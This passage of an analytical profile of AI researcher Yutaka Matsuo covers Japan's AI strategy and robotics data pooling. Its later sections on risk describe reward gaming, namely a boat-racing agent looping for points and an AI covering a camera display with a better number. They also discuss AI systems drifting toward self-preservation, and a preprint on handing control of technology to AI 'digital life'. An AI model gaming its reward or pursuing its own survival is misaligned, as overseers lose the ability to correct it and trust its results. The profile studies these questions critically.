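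In 2019 he helped start a contest for these students, in which venture capitalists value each team's business idea and the highest valuation wins. The 2021 winners, from Fukui, built a device to detect defects in concrete from the sound of a hammer tap. The judges valued it at 600 million yen. Teams from earlier contests had founded three companies by 2021. Matsuo also named 12 start-ups linked to his laboratory, including PKSHA Technology, a publicly traded AI company. The contest valuations are investors' estimates, so the companies are better evidence that the training has practical results.

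In the 2022 slides he advised against expecting research alone to produce innovation. He wanted the state to spread long-term research money widely and thinly, giving priority to researchers in their twenties. In the Panasonic conversation he said start-ups should take risks and explore new areas, while large companies should make products safe and get them into use.

This partly answers a warning published alongside his essay in the 2015 NIRA collection. Masakazu Kobayashi of the KDDI Research Institute wrote that Japanese universities and companies had missed deep learning when it appeared in 2006 and were now hurrying to set up AI institutes. He warned that these would waste taxpayers' money if they were only for show. He thought it mattered more for individual researchers to develop broad vision and clear insight than for the state to fund enormous projects.

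Kobayashi's argument is harder to apply to robot data, because no individual can collect enough of it. Matsuo is a director of the AI Robot Association (AIRoA), which pools this data. His laboratory joined the association's publicly funded project in September 2025, according to *Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory of the University of Tokyo collaborates with AIRoA* (2025). The association planned to train more than 70 researchers and record 100,000 hours of movement with at least 35 robots. With 35 robots, each would record nearly 2,900 hours, or eight hours a day for almost a year. The American company Physical Intelligence had used about 10,000 hours for its model π0. *AI Robot Association Careers*, a recruitment page, gives a larger goal of one million hours from hundreds of humanoid robots.

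*畜産におけるEmbodied AIの活用可能性* (2026), AIRoA's slides on robots for livestock farming, explains how the pool works. People operate robots remotely to record the first data, and AIRoA trains a general model on it. Companies then adapt that model to their own tasks, such as cleaning or carrying, and must return a set amount of new data. They share the general model and compete on what they build with it.

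The scheme addresses the shortage that has held robots back, but it depends on companies being willing to share. Murakami, who used to work at IBM, said at the round table that Japanese companies were very bad at sharing, even in areas where they do not compete.

### Japan's position in 2026

The government's plans now closely resemble what Matsuo proposed in 2016. In its *AIロボティクス戦略* ("AI Robotics Strategy"), the government aims for more than 30% of the world market and sales of 20 trillion yen by 2040, with Japan as a third power beside the United States and China. It is relying on Japan's industrial robots, parts suppliers and workplace data. But the strategy also describes carmakers, chip companies and others, mainly American and Chinese, entering robotics with huge amounts of capital. In 2022 Matsuo had expected few rivals in this part of the market.

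SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda have formed a joint venture to build a trillion-parameter model for robots, cars and factories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI* (2026). Kobayashi warned about enormous projects like this, though private companies are leading this one and Honda plans to use the model in its own vehicles.

Japan is still well behind in general-purpose AI. In Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed*, Tasuku Kashiwamura of the Daiichi Life Research Institute says that Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for advanced AI in cyber defence. The main Japanese challenger is Sakana AI, worth about 400 billion yen according to 東洋経済オンライン's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* (2026). A speaker in a July interview on archive.tw (2026) said in passing that Sakana's Fugu Ultra 1.1 slightly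 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on many benchmarks. If that is right, Japan was closer to the front than Matsuo's "completely behind" suggests.

In late November the government was preparing to declare that Japan would become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, Nippon.com reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). That is a more modest goal than Matsuo set in 2015. In a *Toyo Keizai* article (2026) the same week, PKSHA founder Katsuya Uenoyama similarly argued that Japan could not beat the two countries on scale but might still win through craftsmanship.

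Low use of generative AI in some industries is a difficulty for Matsuo's plan. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) describes a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers, which the government's expert panel considered at its October meeting. In information and communications, 46.8% said their workplace was using or trying out generative AI, as did 38.5% in finance. The share was 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in logistics and transport, and 8.9% in medicine and care. These last three are among the industries where Matsuo saw the greatest need for AI, and the ones where Japan is shortest of workers. The survey tests his plan only indirectly, because it did not cover robots or image recognition.

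The panel also had a comparison based on use of Anthropic's Claude in February 2026, which the economy ministry made from the Matsuo laboratory's "Japan AI Index". Japan was above the world average in computing and office jobs but below it in transport and food service. Matsuo is now one of six members of a working group that will choose, by March 2027, how to measure the national AI plan's progress. The group must decide whether to count public and private investment, and how to tell whether AI has changed how an organisation works.

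## How does he treat the risks of AI?

Since 2015 Matsuo has treated AI as a tool that people can misuse or direct badly, and in his own talks he has shown little worry that it might escape human control. He said this most directly in his October 2015 essay for NIRA. NIRA interviewed its contributors in May and June 2015 and translated the results, so the English wording is not his own.

### The case against fear

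Matsuo's argument in the essay has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is one part of human society, a "subsystem" of it.
2. People set the goal.
3. AI carries out suitable means of reaching that goal.
4. Therefore society will use AI as a tool, and people "will not be enslaved" by it.

He added that even if AI exceeded the human brain, he found it hard to imagine a singularity in which one AI creates another.

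In his November 2016 lecture, Matsuo ruled out the idea that AI would suddenly develop desires of its own, such as the desire to survive, once it passed a certain level. He said that life and intelligence are different things. Intelligence, in his view, is the ability to solve a problem once there is a goal. Living things already have goals, such as surviving, having offspring and helping their companions, and humans use their intelligence to pursue these goals, whereas AI is a technology of intelligence only.

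The dangers he accepted in the lecture come from people, such as criminals who could use AI. He said it would be very easy to build a weapon that fires when it detects a face, so he wanted international discussion of military uses. Better recognition would make surveillance more effective and streets safer, but he thought a "right not to be seen" also needed serious debate. He also said that setting the goal matters a great deal, and that when people's interests conflict, people must decide who gives way.

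Matsuo told his audience that the first company to sell a tomato-picking robot would collect the most data, improve fastest and leave its rivals unable to catch up. He recommended this as a strategy and did not include monopoly in his list of risks.

### How the premises hold up

The claim that AI is a subsystem of society offers little reassurance about AI's risks, because armies and banks are also parts of society and both have done it enormous damage.

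People set goals through the instructions they give, but they have less control over what a system learns in training. In the 2016 lecture, Matsuo said many companies wanted to understand how a trained system behaves. He told them to accept that they could not fully understand it, just as nobody fully understands how a truck driver drives. But if nobody can follow what a system has learned, it is hard to confirm that it has learned the intended goal.

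He still saw this limit in April 2025. According to Boston Global Forum's *Advanced AI Technologies for Government 24/7* (2025), the organiser's summary of a conference speech, he said the inner workings of large neural networks remain partly mysterious, though research is gradually revealing them. He then discussed robots that fold laundry and assemble boxes.

The standard reply to Matsuo's argument is that a system can pursue exactly the goal it was given and still choose methods that nobody would have approved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which ends up using people as raw material. The machine doesn't have to hate humans or have an animal's will to live to do this, so the difference between life and intelligence doesn't answer the objection.

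Something similar, though harmless, has happened in a real system. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored higher than human players usually did.

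People chose the boat's goal, and they mistakenly rewarded points when they wanted it to win. That mistake is harmless in a game, but Osamu Sakura, another contributor to the 2015 NIRA collection, warned that a trivial error involving AI might cause a major incident.

This is evidence against Matsuo's assumption that a machine with a human goal will use suitable means, but it does not show that machines develop a drive to survive. It is still unknown whether a more capable system would resist being stopped only because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task.

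His doubt about AI creating AI is less convincing now that language models can write computer programs and AI developers use them in their own work.

AI is still some way from creating another AI without people, but it now does part of the work of building its successors. This makes the singularity Matsuo described much easier to imagine than it was in 2015.

### The ethics committee

Matsuo had been working on AI ethics before he wrote the NIRA essay. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up its ethics committee in 2014, with him as chair. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016) presented views the committee had broadly agreed on. Its nine authors included the science fiction novelist Satoshi Hase and the science writer Katsue Nagakura.

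Most of the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself posed a risk, because nobody had a workable way to build a machine that could improve by rewriting itself. The article reports that Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, was similarly impatient with the worry and compared it to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. It also reports that the deep learning researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio complained that people confused intelligence with evolved traits, such as the desire to survive. Matsuo made the same distinction in his lecture two months later.

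An appeal to expert opinion should rest on what the experts think now, and Bengio has since changed his mind. In 2023 he signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The article is more careful than the NIRA essay, however. It admits that experts have misjudged technologies before, and it takes seriously a list of possible accidents drawn up by researchers at Google:

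- The designer specifies the wrong objective. The system then causes harmful side effects, or finds a cheap way to score well without doing what the designer wanted.
- The designer knows the right objective, but checking it is expensive, so the system has to generalise from too few checks.
- The objective is right, but the system has poor data or a poor model of its surroundings. It may experiment carelessly or make a bad decision in a situation missing from its training data.

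Matsuo and colleagues wrote that even a specialist would agree that such things could be dangerous, and mentioned Bostrom's paperclip example in a footnote. Within a year of the NIRA essay, Matsuo had therefore co-written a text that made the main objection to it.

The committee thought risks from people were more realistic and needed attention sooner. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a barricaded suspect with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The article suggests that Japan might become known for using AI only for peaceful purposes.

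It also warned, six years before ChatGPT, of a risk it described as largely overlooked. People easily become attached to machines that talk, and the makers could use this to sell them things, draw them into wrongdoing or make them fall in love. A Japanese television programme had shown a man in China who had fallen in love with the chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it.

On employment, the article favors the consultancy McKinsey's view that AI removes tasks more than whole jobs. Station staff in Japan, for example, kept their jobs after automatic ticket gates arrived, but did different work. The article adds that society must still find ways to support people who can't adapt, and that a growing economy has more options for redistributing income than a stagnant one.

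In June 2016 the committee published a draft code of ethics for people who research and develop AI. Its ten headings included fairness, privacy, accountability, and a duty to test systems and warn the public. The society's final guidelines, adopted in February 2017, have nine articles. The last requires AI itself to follow the same rules as the society's members if it is to become a member of society, or something close to one. The article may really be a demand on developers, who would have to build AI that can follow the rules, but its wording fits awkwardly with the 2015 essay, since nobody asks a tool to follow rules.

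### From the singularity to guardrails

The moderator of the April 2024 round table began by asking what the singularity would mean for humanity. Matsuo said this was not necessarily a good place to start because the discussion would wander. He preferred to talk about industries that could already use generative AI, though he also expected several more major breakthroughs.

When the moderator asked about disadvantages, Matsuo listed technical problems. He said developers needed to be clearer about what data their models learn from, and needed better controls, or "guardrails", to stop a model from producing output that could lead to danger or discrimination. He wanted research on both.

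These priorities were sensible for chatbots, but they mostly concern the text a model produces. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can also cause harm through their actions. A filter for offensive or dangerous text would not necessarily stop an agent from breaking into a server.

Matsuo called Japan's response to AI "very impressive", though here too he was partly assessing his own work. He thought the European Union had chosen strong regulation and the United States was concentrating on innovation, while Japan and Britain were balancing the two. He also said that AI policy had to work for the economy.

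### The councils' line on regulation

The councils' texts are better evidence of what Matsuo was prepared to accept as chair than of what he would have written alone. One of the earliest, the AI Strategy Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* from May 2023 (which calls the body the "AI Strategic Council"), calls for "guardrails". It proposes that developers, providers and users first assess the risks themselves, with the government joining in where necessary, and that existing law deal with whatever it can.

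The summary lists seven concerns: leaks of confidential or personal data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, education, copyright and unemployment. It does not list the risk of a system going beyond its instructions, though the members promised to look for risks that might arise later.

Matsuo led both the AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, which issued an interim report in February 2025. The study group had met seven times and interviewed 15 researchers, businesses and others. According to the council's *Overviews of Interim Report*, the aim was to promote innovation while reducing risks, and to make Japan the friendliest country in the world for developing and using AI. The report called for prompt legislation because Japan was behind other countries in both development and use, and the public had many concerns. It proposed a national AI plan, government guidelines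 in line with international principles, and powers to investigate problems and advise companies.

The AI law parliament passed that May follows this design closely. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases of harm and give guidance, but the law sets no penalties. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply.

Akiko Murakami of the AI Safety Institute made a good case for this approach at the round table. Speaking personally, she said that laws take time to come into force and that rigid ones will struggle to keep up with the technology. She preferred guidelines that the government could update as AI changes. She also thought companies would use AI more confidently if they knew the limits, since complete freedom can make people more afraid.

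A company can ignore guidelines. Masakazu Kobayashi raised a similar problem in the 2015 NIRA collection when he pointed out that a planned UN treaty on AI weapons would not be binding. He thought people would have to stay vigilant and apply restrictions when necessary.

By late 2026 the debate had moved on to whether to amend the AI law. The AI Strategic Council had allowed for amendments in the interim report, saying the government should keep reviewing the legal system to deal with future risks.

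Several AI companies published safety reports on their models before any law required it, which supports the view that companies will disclose problems voluntarily. But a company that writes its own report also decides what to leave out. A system built on self-assessment needs someone outside the company to check, and the Japanese law gives the government little power to insist on such checks.

Penalties would help most with companies that operate in Japan, and less with the most advanced models, which American companies mostly develop and test in the United States. That is a fair reason for the councils to emphasize international rules, but not for leaving penalties out of the domestic law.

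### A preprint on handing over control

One paper Matsuo co-wrote takes a completely different approach. *Life revolution scenario* proposes that humans eventually hand control of technology to a society of AI agents, which it calls digital life. The first author is Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. He and Matsuo submitted the preprint on 26 February 2023, according to its record page, the same month Matsuo told the ruling party how AI would change office work.

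The authors start from the claim that all life shares one ultimate goal, the "survival of information". Technology has made the world smaller and its weapons more destructive, so those who control technology must be wise enough to govern it and must avoid destroying one another. The authors think humans will fail at both, because AI may surpass human intelligence and because humans, like other living things, keep making near-copies of themselves that compete for limited resources.

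Yamakawa and Matsuo break this danger into 17 linked problems, using a type of diagram from the study of accidents and failures. They argue that digital life would solve seven of the most basic ones, and that this would lead to solutions for the rest. Digital beings could design offspring unlike themselves and test the designs in simulation. They could communicate more reliably than humans, and could shut down and restart later without dying. A shared system would keep each one's goals consistent with those of the whole society.

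In the authors' scenario, humans and digital life first coexist, then AI stays in the background and protects humans, and finally AI becomes their successor. The authors want humans to raise digital life "with parental love". Digital agents modelled on people would speak for humanity, because biological humans would be too slow to take part.

The starting point is weak because the authors admit that their reasoning does not prove that life has this goal, and they adopt it because they see no promising alternative. The proposed solution is also doubtful, since software is far easier to copy than an animal, and digital beings might compete for computers and energy as living things compete for food. The authors also say there is no guarantee that digital life would keep the values humans gave it.

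The preprint also contradicts Matsuo's 2016 lecture, in which he said that AI could not suddenly develop the desires of a living thing. Yamakawa and Matsuo write that even if people give digital life helpful goals, "they will likely become more concerned with their own survival over time". The reason is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require some of the same means. Almost any long-term task is easier for a machine that keeps running, has more resources and avoids interference. On this view, a machine with a goal and enough intelligence to see what would help can seek survival without a biological instinct.

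They also give a simple example of a system that defeats its goal. An AI earns a reward according to the number its camera reads on a display, and it learns to cover the display with a piece of paper showing a better number.

Matsuo may have changed his mind between 2016 and 2023, but co-authorship is poor evidence for that. Yamakawa was the corresponding author and used an email address at Matsuo's laboratory, and heads of laboratories often sign papers whose main ideas are someone else's. The subject is clearly Yamakawa's, and he returned to it in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, which is about how humanity might survive alongside superintelligence.

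Yamakawa reworked the first half of the preprint, without Matsuo as an author, in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024). He explained that the original had been withdrawn from a journal after careful consideration, and that the new version put more emphasis on humanity's survival. It makes a much milder proposal, that digital life might support human society.

Matsuo was already familiar with these ideas, though. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa recalled that Matsuo had helped start the Whole Brain Architecture group, which hoped to build AI modelled on the brain and held its first open seminar in December 2013. By signing the preprint, Matsuo showed that he thought the scenario was worth publishing. A year later, at the round table, he did not want to begin with the singularity.

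### The UN panel

Matsuo now also works on AI risk as a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which issued a preliminary report in 2026. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what to do. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so Matsuo doesn't represent Japan there. But a report by 40 people is even weaker evidence of his own opinion than a paper with one co-author.
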